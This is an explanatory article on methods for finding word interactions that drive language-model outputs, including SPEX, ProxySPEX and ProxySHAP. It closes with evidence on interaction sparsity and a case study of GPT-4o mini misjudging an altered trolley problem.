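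SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the experimenter can run them in parallel, but early results can't guide later runs. If the first thousand runs show that most of the prompt is irrelevant, the other 26,000 still test all of it.

With these settings, the method cannot find groups of more than five words. Converting the remaining coefficients into AND interactions would attribute part of a six-word effect to groups of five, as in the earlier example of a surrogate with one missing coefficient.

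Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse. If a prompt had thousands of medium-sized coefficients, no single coefficient would dominate any bin. They also report that the older algorithm they started from failed on every problem in their study until they modified it, and they leave a theoretical analysis of the modified version to later work. The evidence for SPEX is therefore how well its surrogates predict model outputs, rather than a proof that it finds every large interaction.

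### ProxySPEX: searching with decision trees

Butler and colleagues, a team that includes most of the people behind SPEX, replaced SPEX's coding method with ordinary machine learning. ProxySPEX masks words at random, with no switches or shifts, and records the language model's scores. It then trains a proxy, a model that takes little compute to run, to predict those scores from the masks.

The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one word is present, then splits each part by another word, and so on, until it assigns a predicted score to each final part, called a leaf. Boosting trains many trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. A path that tests "never" and then "fails" can represent the two words' joint effect even if no one listed that pair beforehand.

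A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed by working upward from the leaves. Each split combines the coefficients from two branches, one where a word is masked and one where it is present. Half their sum gives the coefficients of groups without that word, and half their difference (masked minus present) gives the coefficients of groups with it.

Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails", and its four leaves match the invented scores exactly. In the branch where "never" is masked, the scores are 0 and −2, which gives an average of −1 and a coefficient of +1 for "fails". In the branch where "never" is present, the scores are −1 and +3, which gives an average of +1 and a coefficient of −2. Combining the branches gives:

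- (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 for the empty group
- (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 for "never"
- (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 for "fails"
- (1 + 2)/2 = +1.5 for the pair

These are the same coefficients as before. For many trees, the coefficients simply add up.

The trees usually produce too many coefficients to read. Butler and colleagues found that keeping about 200 of the largest predicts the model's output about as well as keeping them all. An optional last step uses regression to refit those 200 to the original scores, and ProxySPEX keeps the refitted values only if they better predict the scores for held-out masks.

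A short list also lets a standard optimization program calculate which five or ten words to mask for the largest predicted change in the answer. With an arbitrary formula, this would require another enormous search.

### Why trees can find a group of four

Trees choose each split greedily, by how much it immediately improves the prediction, so they can find a large group if its words also affect the average score individually. Take the invented model in which four words together lower the score by 8 and no smaller group has any effect. When the other words are masked at random, keeping the first of the four lowers the average score by only 1, because the other three are all present in just one mask in eight. Among the masks that keep the first word, keeping a second lowers the average by 2. The third then lowers it by 4 and the fourth by 8, so the group becomes easier to detect with each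 split.

Butler and colleagues base ProxySPEX on their finding that real models usually leave such trails in their Fourier coefficients. They measured this with the direct subset rate. For each group among the k largest coefficients, they calculated the fraction of the groups formed by removing one word that are also among the k largest, and then averaged these fractions. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, "never", "fails" and the pair "never impress". The first three fractions are 1, and the pair's fraction is 1/2 because "impress" is missing from the list, so the rate is 87.5%.

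On 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, the direct subset rate was consistently above 80%. The researchers obtained the coefficients with SPEX, which decodes each group separately and doesn't need its subgroups to be large, so the test isn't circular.

The 80% figure calls for caution, partly because a single word automatically scores 100% if the empty group is on the list. The empty group usually is, since its coefficient is the average score. A list with many single words will therefore have a high rate regardless of its larger groups. A stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, fell as the list grew longer, though Butler and colleagues read it as still favoring hierarchy. A single AND interaction also produces a perfect hierarchy by construction. The two models tested were also relatively simple. DistilBERT is a small text classifier, and CLIP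 matches images with captions. Neither writes text, so the 80% figure was not measured on chat models like GPT-4o mini.

### A tenfold saving, with a blind spot

For a prompt of n words, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. For 47 words, that is about 520 to 2,090 runs, compared with 27,648 for SPEX. They report that ProxySPEX needs about ten times fewer runs to reach the same accuracy. The speedup is smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The saved runs matter more when the model under study is slower.

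SPEX doesn't work well with so few masks. With 8n log₂ n masks, it identified influential features no better than a simple additive method in three of the four tasks.

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to look for which of 50,000 training images influenced an image classifier's prediction. Each run takes a great deal of computation because it requires training a new classifier on half of the images. They reused 300,000 runs from earlier research, well under half of n log₂ n, and still found interacting pairs and triples of images that looked sensible.

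ProxySPEX works poorly when a group of words affects the score but its smaller subsets do not. If the score depends only on whether an even or odd number of four words is present, no single word, pair or triple changes the average score, so a greedy tree is no more likely to split on those four words than on any others. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no effects from smaller groups, where the trees predicted the function poorly. SPEX is better suited to this case, since ten large coefficients are easy to separate.

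Large AND interactions are difficult for a different reason. Random masking keeps each word about half the time, so ten particular words appear together in only about one mask in 1,024, or about two masks in a budget of 2,090 runs. Tree depth also matters, because a tree that tests at most three words on any path cannot represent a group of four. Butler and colleagues use cross-validation, a check on held-out masks, to choose a depth limit of three, five or none.

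### Correcting the proxy's mistakes

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) keep the tree proxy but raise two objections to how ProxySPEX uses it. First, the time to extract Fourier coefficients can quadruple with each additional level of tree depth, which forces users to take shortcuts with deep trees. Second, the resulting interactions describe the trees, which may differ from the model.

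The ProxySHAP method computes interactions directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. A leaf of a tree applies only when certain words are present and certain others are masked. An exact formula gives the Shapley or Banzhaf interactions for such a condition, so the program can add up the contributions of the leaves. The time per interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees, not exponentially with their depth.

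ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors. It subtracts the trees' predictions from the model's actual scores, estimates the interactions in the remainder by sampling, and adds them to those from the trees. This removes the proxy's bias in principle, but at higher orders the sampling is so noisy that it often makes the estimates worse. The bound on its variance for Shapley interactions grows as n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of features, k is the order and m is the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). For groups of four in the 47-word trolley prompt, n^(k−1) is 47³, or about 104,000, so the correction is probably best left out.

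Without it, ProxySHAP has the same main limitation as ProxySPEX. It gives a non-zero score only to combinations of words that occur together on some path through a tree, and the trees are still built greedily.

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and molecules. Its errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX and a leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. These errors measure how far the estimates are from the true values of an interaction index, so ProxySHAP may not predict a model's outputs that much better. Many of the tabular tests used boosted trees as the model to be explained, which favors a tree proxy. The researchers acknowledge this and report that the advantage persisted for other kinds of models. Their code builds on shapiq, which also supplied some of the methods that SPEX was compared with.

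### Surrogates that follow a graph

A different kind of surrogate suits inputs whose parts have known connections, such as the atoms in a molecule. Heidari and Rabusseau represent the table of all 2ⁿ scores as a tensor network, a set of small tables, one for each atom, linked along the chemical bonds. The capacity of each link limits how much the atoms on one side of it can change the effect of the atoms on the other.

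This works well when distant atoms interact only weakly. On small molecules, the surrogate matched exact Shapley values almost perfectly with as few as 50 runs, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer runs than sampling methods. But training it can be slow. In one comparison, explaining a molecule once took 198 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a competing method designed for graphs. The tensor network was faster on average only for more than about 20 separate calculations on the same molecule. Its estimates of third-order interactions were also much less accurate than its Shapley values until the researchers added masks chosen to reveal those interactions.

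Heidari and Rabusseau tested only molecules and proteins, so it's unclear how well this would carry over to prompts. A sentence could be treated as a chain of neighboring words, but the two occurrences of "trolley" in the altered problem are 27 words apart, and any joint effect would have to pass through every link between them. A graph based on grammar might work better.

### Searching for AND interactions directly

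An effect that occurs only when four words are all present takes 16 Fourier coefficients to represent but only one AND interaction, so searching for the coefficients seems wasteful. Erginbas and colleagues instead search for AND interactions with a strategy from group testing, the practice of testing pooled samples to find a few infected people.

The score of the full prompt is the sum of all its AND interactions. Masking a set of words removes every interaction that involves any of them. One additional run therefore splits the total into two parts, the interactions that involve at least one masked word and those that involve none. If a part adds up to zero, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it keeps splitting that part until each remaining part contains only one interaction.

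Finding s interactions of at most d words each in an n-word prompt takes a number of runs proportional to s·d·log(n/d), which is provably close to the theoretical minimum. For 100 interactions of up to four words in a 47-word prompt, this expression is about 1,400, which must be multiplied by an unspecified constant to get the number of runs. Each run depends on the result of the one before, so the runs can't be done in parallel. A second version needs about d times as many runs but groups them into a limited number of rounds. An earlier algorithm, *Learning to Understand*, fixed all its masks in advance, but its guarantees relied on the assumption that the interactions were scattered at random among the words, which is implausible for language.

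The discarding step is risky because it assumes that interactions never cancel out, and in language they easily can. In the invented "not good" example, "good" has an AND interaction of +2 and the pair has −2. The full prompt scores 0, so the algorithm would stop after its first run and report no interactions. Redundant words cause a similar problem. If "superb" and "wonderful" each add 2 alone but only 2 together, the interactions that involve "superb" are +2 and −2. A split on "superb" would discard both and attribute the entire effect to "wonderful".

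Noise creates the opposite problem. When scores are slightly random, almost no total is exactly zero, so the algorithm can discard almost nothing. Erginbas and colleagues name noise as an open question. A version for language models would need to treat totals below some threshold as zero, but it would then also discard small real effects and effects that nearly cancel out.

### Looking inside the model

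All these methods treat the model as a black box. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) combines masking with access to the model's internals. Its method for language models, Meta-AttnLRP, builds on AttnLRP. AttnLRP starts from the output and works backward through the network's layers, dividing the output score among the input tokens. This requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't apply it to GPT-4o mini.

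AttnLRP alone gives one score per token. To measure interactions, Meta-AttnLRP masks other tokens and records how the score of a chosen token changes. It then uses the Shapley value to divide these changes among the other tokens. The influence of "pulmonary" on the score of "embolism" may differ from the reverse influence. In a medical prompt given to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the presence of "embolism" made "pulmonary" matter more, but the presence of "pulmonary" made "embolism" matter less.

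The same construction works with Shapley values in place of AttnLRP, and there it's easy to follow. For "never fails", "never" alone has an effect of −1 and "fails" contributes +3 to the score of "never", which adds up to its Shapley value of 2. (In this version, the influence is always the same in both directions.)

Meta-AttnLRP reports only pairs. With the Shapley version, an effect of −8 that needs four words would appear as 12 directed influences of −0.67 each, one for each ordered pair, so a reader couldn't tell that all four words have to be present. The evidence that the method works on language is also thin so far. Baniecki and colleagues checked whether it recovers pairs of words that people had marked as belonging together, such as negations, and they describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts. Agreement with human labels is encouraging, but a model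 might combine words that no person would have marked.

### Which method to use on a 47-word prompt

The table applies the published settings to a prompt as long as the altered trolley problem. It omits the tensor network because the prompt has no graph.

| Method | Runs for 47 words | Runs can happen in parallel | Largest group it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX (b = 8) | 27,648 | yes | 5 words |
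| ProxySPEX | about 520 to 2,090 | yes | depends on tree depth |
| ProxySHAP without correction | set by the user | yes | depends on tree depth |
| Adaptive search for AND interactions | proportional to about 1,400, for 100 interactions of up to 4 words | no, or only in rounds | set by the user |
| Meta-AttnLRP | 1,472 if each word is one token, plus backward passes | yes | 2 words |

For a commercial model with noisy scores, SPEX and the tree-based methods are the realistic choices. ProxySPEX is a sensible place to start because it needs fewer model calls than SPEX. If its trees predict the model's scores badly, SPEX is worth the extra calls, because the important groups may contain no smaller subsets whose effects would lead the trees to them.

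Checking a particular group takes fewer runs than searching for one. Once a method has singled out four words, an experimenter can keep the rest of the prompt in place and run all 16 combinations of those words 100 times each, for a total of 1,600 new runs. If the random error is 0.5 per run and varies independently between runs, the error of the fourth-order interaction falls from 2 to 0.2. The experimenter is also testing one group instead of 178,365, so a large value is very unlikely to be due to chance. A ProxySPEX search followed by this check would take about 3,700 runs, less than a seventh of what SPEX needs for the search alone.

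## How much of a language model's output depends on combinations?

A search like SPEX can return a list of combinations even when they barely affect the output. To see how much they matter, Kang and colleagues measured how well different surrogates predict a model's scores on 10,000 random test masks per text, each of which hides about half of the features. They used the standard measure

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

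A surrogate that predicts every score exactly gets 1. One that always predicts the average score gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative number.

Because Fourier terms are orthogonal, R² also shows how the variation divides among orders. The best formula with groups of up to k features has an R² equal to the sum of those groups' squared coefficients divided by the sum of all squared coefficients, with the empty group left out of both sums. For "never fails", the coefficients −1, −0.5 and +1.5 have squares of 1, 0.25 and 2.25, so single words account for 1.25/3.5 = 36% of the variation and the pair for the other 64%. If the model always gives the same score to the same masked text, any variation that the best additive formula leaves unexplained must come from combinations.

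### Film reviews and multi-step questions

In the first task, the model judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the features are words. In the second, HotpotQA, it answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. For example, a question about the birthplace of a film's director needs one sentence that names the director and another that gives the birthplace.

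For inputs with 8 to 15 features, Kang and colleagues could fit formulas that include every group of up to four features. The first two results columns show their R² values, for the Banzhaf value in the top row and for Faith-Banzhaf in the other rows. The last two columns are calculated for an invented score that depends only on a single AND interaction.

| Largest group in the formula | Film reviews | HotpotQA | One AND of three features | One AND of four features |
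|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On short reviews, single words explain 84% of the variation in the model's output, and pairs explain another 12 percentage points. On HotpotQA, combinations account for 62% of the variation. Pairs explain 25 percentage points, triples 14, and groups of four 7. The remaining 16 points come from larger groups or from errors in the fit.

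Three sentences are enough to answer any of the HotpotQA questions. If the score depended only on whether all three were present, pairs would reach 0.86 and triples 1.00. The actual curve starts near that level but rises much more slowly, so other groups of sentences must also matter. This is plausible because the value function measures how likely the model is to repeat its original answer, correct or not, and sentences a person would consider irrelevant can change that probability.

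The invented columns also show why the orders shouldn't be read too literally. When a score requires four features together, a formula with only single features and pairs still reaches an R² of 0.67, although no single feature or pair has any effect alone. So an R² of 0.96 for pairs means that pairs are enough to predict most scores of half-masked reviews, but the model's output may still sometimes depend on three or four words at once.

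Both models are small and dated. DistilBERT, which classified the reviews, came out in 2019. Llama 3.2 3B, which answered the questions, is a 3-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024.

### What changes in longer inputs

The questions in a third dataset, DROP, require counting, adding or sorting information from a passage. Llama 3.2 3B answered these too, and the words of the passage were the features. The next table gives the percentage of the variation explained by the additive Banzhaf fit and by SPEX.

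| Input | Explained by single features | Added by SPEX | Unexplained by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68 | 25 | 7 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59 | 12 | 29 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29 | 29 | 42 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 43 | 24 | 33 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 44 | 4 | 52 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 48 | 7 | 45 |
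| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38 | 49 | 13 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45 | 12 | 43 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53 | 10 | 37 |

SPEX's advantage over single features generally shrinks as inputs get longer. For reviews, this happens even though combinations matter more. The share that single words explain falls from 84% to 59%, which leaves 41% for combinations in the longest reviews, and SPEX finds only 12 of those 41 points. For HotpotQA, single sentences explain more in longer inputs, but SPEX also misses more than in the shortest ones.

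Noise probably explains little of the remaining variation. The researchers measured either a classifier's score or the probability of a fixed answer, and neither involves randomly sampling text. The additive fits should also have little estimation error, because they used at least 16,128 runs to estimate at most about 2,000 numbers. So most of the remaining variation probably consists of real joint effects that SPEX missed, perhaps because they are numerous and individually small.

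Including every small group sometimes works better than SPEX when it is feasible. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with triples reached an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with pairs reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on inputs for which methods that include every small group take too long.

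SPEX also keeps fewer coefficients as reviews get longer, from about 370 for 8–15 words to 82 for the longest group. Those 82 coefficients predict the scores better than an additive formula with over a thousand numbers, which shows that a few terms can account for much of the variation in scores. But the search used the same number of bins at every length, so the decline may partly reflect what the search could detect.

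Independent evidence suggests that most pairs of tokens in a long text interact weakly. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured pairwise interactions in GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. The interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens moved further apart, and as the pair moved further from the token the model was predicting. Pairs inside fixed expressions such as "break a leg" often interacted more strongly than average, though in GPT-2 this was clear only at larger distances.

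The results for the longest reviews may be unreliable because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Unless the researchers split these reviews, the model never processed most of their words. The samples were also small, with 20 reviews in each length group and 100 questions in total for each of the other two datasets, so the rise and fall in the DROP figures could be due to chance differences between the passages in each group.

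### Why SHAP is the wrong baseline

SHAP does far worse than any method in the table. Its R² for reviews falls from 0.62 for 8–15 words to −17.31 for the longest group. But SHAP wasn't designed to predict scores under random masking. Shapley values have to add up to the difference in score between the full prompt and the fully masked one. SHAP's poor results therefore don't show that interactions beat single-word explanations by an enormous margin.

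The invented model in which four words together lower the score by 8 shows how these goals conflict. Each word has a Shapley value of −2. Adding the Shapley values of the words present correctly predicts 0 with no words and −8 with all four, but it predicts −4 with two words, when the true score is 0. Over all 16 masks, the R² is −3.27. The best additive formula starts at 1.5 and subtracts 1 per word, which raises the R² to 0.27, but it predicts −2.5 for the full prompt, where the true score is −8.

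SHAP's negative R² comes mostly from testing it on a task it wasn't designed for. Kang and colleagues call the decline unsurprising. Faith-Shap, which also gives extra weight to nearly empty and nearly full prompts, has the same problem. With pairs on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap's R² was −19.14, while Faith-Banzhaf's was 0.63.

LIME, the Banzhaf value and LASSO are fairer baselines because they fit an additive formula to the masked scores. (LASSO is a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero.) LIME gives more weight to lightly masked versions, but its R² was within 0.02 of the Banzhaf fit's in every length group except one. SPEX leads these baselines by 4 to 49 points, depending on the task and length.

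### Testing the explanation by removing words

R² mostly reflects predictions for texts with half their features missing, but someone debugging an answer cares about the full prompt and small changes to it. The removal test is closer to that use. The experimenter uses the surrogate to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, masks them, runs the model, and records the actual change as a fraction of the original score.

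Interactions help here because additive scores don't show when words are redundant, meaning that masking only some of them doesn't change the output. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX was competitive with pairwise methods on reviews and better than every alternative on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, SPEX beat the additive methods, which were the only alternatives still feasible.

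Butler and colleagues ran the same test with ProxySPEX. The features identified with it changed the output over 20% more than those identified with additive methods. Thies and colleagues ran a related test on CLIP, which matches images with captions. They inserted and deleted features in order of estimated importance. Across 200 image–caption pairs, ProxySHAP without its correction step gave better results than ProxySPEX and took about a tenth of the time.

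Success on such tests shows that a method found influential words, but it doesn't confirm each listed interaction. A surrogate could identify the right four words to mask but be wrong about whether the model needs all four or any one of them.

### Comparing combinations with human labels

HotpotQA includes labels for the sentences a person needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions, calculated the fraction of sentences in each that were labeled, and averaged the fractions. For example, a pair with two labeled sentences scores 1 and a pair with one scores 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

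SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of training masks, and came close to its best result with relatively few masks. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. The chance of picking those three at random is 1 in 341,376.

The average score is weaker evidence for combinations, because a labeled sentence listed alone also scores 1. A method can therefore do well without finding any joint effect, and the comparison included no additive method. The labels also describe what a person needs, but a model may have memorized the answer in training or may predict it from a single sentence. An accurate explanation of that model would then score badly.

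### More runs don't rescue an additive formula

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO on long inputs from four datasets: reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 features per pair. They fitted both methods to the same masks and tested them on 1,000 other masks per input. ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO's on average.

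The trend in R² is more informative than the average. As the number of masks increased, LASSO's R² leveled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising. A plateau would be expected if LASSO was missing joint effects, which no additive formula can represent. If it had only lacked data, more masks would have closed the gap.

The size of the text-generating models is unclear. The main text lists two Llama models with 8 billion parameters for HotpotQA and DROP, but the appendix lists Llama 3.2 3B for both datasets.

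### Measurements on newer models

*Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports results for somewhat larger models, using lists of ten items. For Qwen2.5-7B, single effects explain 87.3% of the variation in output, and adding pairs raises this to 96.8%. The total for Llama-3.1-8B is similar, at 95.2%. These figures are closer to those for film reviews than to those for HotpotQA, so the importance of combinations seems to depend heavily on the task.

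Other studies count large AND and OR interactions instead of dividing up the variation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to match a model's outputs on all masked inputs with little error. For ten words, 3% would be about 31 of 1,024 interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled the interactions from 20 inputs for each pairing of model and dataset, and found that most were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* found the same pattern in models such as Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4.

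Matching the outputs on every mask is stronger evidence of sparsity than a graph on which most interactions look small. Such graphs usually show each interaction relative to the largest one, so a single strong interaction makes the rest look negligible. But a thousand interactions at 1% of the maximum could add up to ten times its size. Pooling interactions across the 20 inputs makes this worse, since the strongest may come from just one input. The method can also make the results sparser, as when researchers choose the split between AND and OR terms that minimizes their total size.

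*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studied features inside a model instead of words in a prompt. It tested how well formulas rank sets of these features by their effect on the model's behavior. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the average agreement with the true ranking from 0.978 to 0.996, and agreement improved in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. Pairs also worked better than an equal number of randomly chosen triples. But ranking is easier than predicting scores, so these values aren't comparable with R².

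The largest models named in these studies have about 14 billion parameters, probably a small fraction of the size of the leading commercial systems. No comparable order-by-order measurement seems to exist for those systems.

### Why transformers may favor small groups

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives one theoretical reason to expect low orders. The paper covers how transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, compute functions of a string of bits, and it uses a measure called average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all strings. For parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), it equals the string's length n, because every flip changes the output. For a majority vote it is roughly √n, and for a function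 that reads only the first bit it is 1.

In Fourier terms, average sensitivity is the sum of |S| F(S)² over all groups S. Dividing it by the sum of the squared coefficients, again without the empty group, gives the average order of the variation. The R² values above give an average order of about 1.2 for short reviews. For short HotpotQA inputs, it is at least 2.4 if the remaining 16% of the variation belongs to groups of five or more.

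Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its outputs on long inputs. In the limit, the average squared change is at least the sensitivity divided by 2n, where n is the input length, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The sensitivity divided by 2n is 1/2 for parity at any input length, but it falls toward zero for a majority vote, so the theorem gives no meaningful bound in that case. Weight settings that compute highly sensitive functions are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to find them or stay there.

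The theorem doesn't rule out a joint effect of four words. The parity of four particular bits has a sensitivity of 4 regardless of input length, and transformers learn such functions well. The invented AND of four words has an average order of about 2.1, because much of its variation appears in single-word and pair coefficients. The theory gives reason to doubt that transformers learn functions that depend on most of a long prompt at once, but they could still learn ones that depend on groups of three to five words.

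The theorem also assumes that inputs are built from two symbols and that the network's width is more than 12 times its number of layers, and it holds in the limit of long inputs. It applies to real prompts only by analogy. Keeping or masking each word is also a two-way choice, but every position in a real prompt has its own word. The brittleness disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps, as many current models do before they answer.

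Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They attribute sparse interactions to the task and not to the network's architecture. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- No AND interaction exceeds some maximum order.
- On average, the model's confidence in the correct answer rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Confidence doesn't collapse when words are missing. If the share of visible words falls by half, at least 0.5^p of the average score must remain, for some constant p.

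The third assumption limits how much large groups of words can contribute to the score. Random masking rarely leaves every word in a large group visible, so if such groups produced most of the score, masking half the words would remove nearly all of it. In tests on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, p was about 0.9 to 1.5, so masking half the words left at least 35% to 54% of the score.

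Ren and colleagues derive from these assumptions an upper bound on the number of large interactions, which they define as those at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. They analyzed ten words from each sentence, which have 1,024 possible interactions. The average bound was between 184 and 293, depending on the model, and the average number of large interactions they found was between 29 and 51.

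The proof supports low order less strongly than sparsity because it assumes a maximum order from the start. Its bound also becomes loose when positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, because the third assumption limits their sum rather than their number. Ren and colleagues list cases where sparsity fails, including noisy outputs, parity tasks and large OR effects described only with AND terms.

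The second assumption held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences tested. Interactions were still fairly sparse in the rest, with 43 to 80 large ones on average, but the proof doesn't cover those sentences. It also wouldn't cover a prompt for which the model's confidence in the correct answer falls rather than rises as more of the prompt becomes visible. A puzzle that closely resembles a famous one but has a different answer could easily have this effect.

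## What did attribution find in the altered trolley problem?

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers have debated such cases since Philippa Foot published an early version in 1967. Language models learn from internet text, which contains many retellings of the problem.

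Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that no dilemma remains. The trolley is heading away from the five people tied to the track. "You" are near a lever that can switch the trolley's direction, and the story ends with a warning that pulling it may strain you because you haven't stretched. The model then has to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false.

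The right answer is "True" because the trolley threatens nobody, pulling the lever might send it back toward the five people, and you could hurt yourself. But GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

### How the researchers measured it

The model version was gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text) told it to answer with one word and warned that anything else would count as incorrect. The model therefore couldn't write out any reasoning first.

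The researchers masked words by replacing them with [UNK]. They masked only the 47 words of the story and always left the true-or-false statement in place. SPEX could therefore score "trolley" or "away", but not the "not" in "You should not pull the lever". When every word of the story was masked, the model still received a statement about pulling a lever.

The value function was the usual one for true-or-false questions, the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so a negative score here means the model favored the wrong answer, "False". If the model gave "False" a probability of 92.1% and "True" the remaining 7.9%, the unmasked prompt scored ln(0.079/0.921), or about −2.46. This is an estimate, because Kang and colleagues don't report how many runs the 92.1% is based on or which sampling settings they used.

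### What SHAP and SPEX found

SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". The last sentence, about the strain, seemed to push the model toward the right answer.

SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues call this "emblematic of the original problem's formulation" and suggest that the model may be overfit, meaning it has learned the familiar version too closely to respond to the change. On their 2025 conference poster, they likewise describe a strong interaction between words common in the standard problem.

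These two results are compatible. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among its words, so a four-word AND interaction of −4 would lower each word's score by 1, for "pulling" as much as for "trolley". But "pulling" is also part of the warning about strain, which is a reason to leave the lever alone. If that role added 0.8 to its score, its Shapley value would be only −0.2, and a reader of the SHAP scores would probably overlook the word.

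The evidence doesn't establish the claim that the model is overfit. Attribution can show that certain words push this model toward "False", but explaining why would require evidence about its training.

### Replacing the words with synonyms

The 2025 paper doesn't include a test of whether changing the four words corrects the answer, but Butler and colleagues report one in their 2026 article. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate fell to near zero.

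This evidence is valuable because it comes from a complete, readable prompt rather than one full of placeholders. But the article gives the result in two sentences and leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge it.

| Result | Source | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| "False" 92.1% of the time | Kang and colleagues | number of runs, sampling settings |
| Both occurrences of "trolley" most harmful in SHAP | Kang and colleagues | size of the scores in the text |
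| Negative four-word interaction in SPEX | Kang and colleagues | size and margin of error, R² of the surrogate for this prompt, which "lever" (the story has two) |
| Little change after replacing "trolley" | Butler and colleagues | failure rates, number of runs |
| Failures near zero after replacing all four words | Butler and colleagues | exact failure rate, number of runs, synonyms for "pulling" and "lever", whether the true-or-false statement changed too |

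The wording of the statement could matter a lot. If the story now mentions a "handle" but the statement still says "You should not pull the lever," then "True" is an easy answer because the story no longer contains a lever, which has nothing to do with the trolley problem. If the researchers also changed the statement, the improvement might come from the new statement rather than the new story.

The test also doesn't compare SHAP and SPEX fairly. It changed two words to test SHAP's finding and four to test SPEX's, and changing more words will usually have a larger effect. A fairer test would replace the four words with the most negative SHAP scores. It would also help to replace four other words from the classic story, such as "runaway", "people", "tied" and "track". If that worked equally well, the error would depend on how much familiar wording remains, not on the four words SPEX identified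 in particular.

### Do the two findings contradict each other?

The sign of the interaction suggests that it takes all four words to push the model toward "False". If any one of them were enough, the fourth-order interaction would be positive, as in the earlier four-word examples. But if all four were needed, replacing "trolley" should have corrected the answer, and it didn't. That looks more like redundancy, where the remaining words are enough to produce the error.

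Even redundancy is a guess, because the article reports results for only three of the 16 ways to keep or replace the four words: all original, both occurrences of "trolley" replaced, and all four replaced. It gives no result for replacing only "pulling" and "lever". If that were enough to bring failures near zero, "trolley" would hardly matter in the complete prompt.

The researchers don't discuss this conflict, so the possible reconciliations below are inferences. The scores in them are invented, except for the estimated starting point of −2.46.

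**A synonym removes less than a mask does.** "A runaway [UNK]" could be a horse or a train, but "a runaway tram" is still recognizably the trolley problem. Foot's own version had a runaway tram. SHAP and SPEX measured the effect of hiding "trolley", so the weak effect of "tram" shows that the exact word isn't essential but doesn't refute either method. This is only part of the explanation, because replacing all four words with synonyms did help, so the synonyms must have removed something that mattered.

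**A large change in the score may barely change the answer.** The value function uses log-odds, while the replacement test counts wrong answers. Starting from −2.46, the two are related like this:

| Increase in the score | New score | Share of "False" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.46 | 92% |
| 1 | −1.46 | 81% |
| 2 | −0.46 | 61% |
| 4 | +1.54 | 18% |
| 6 | +3.54 | 3% |

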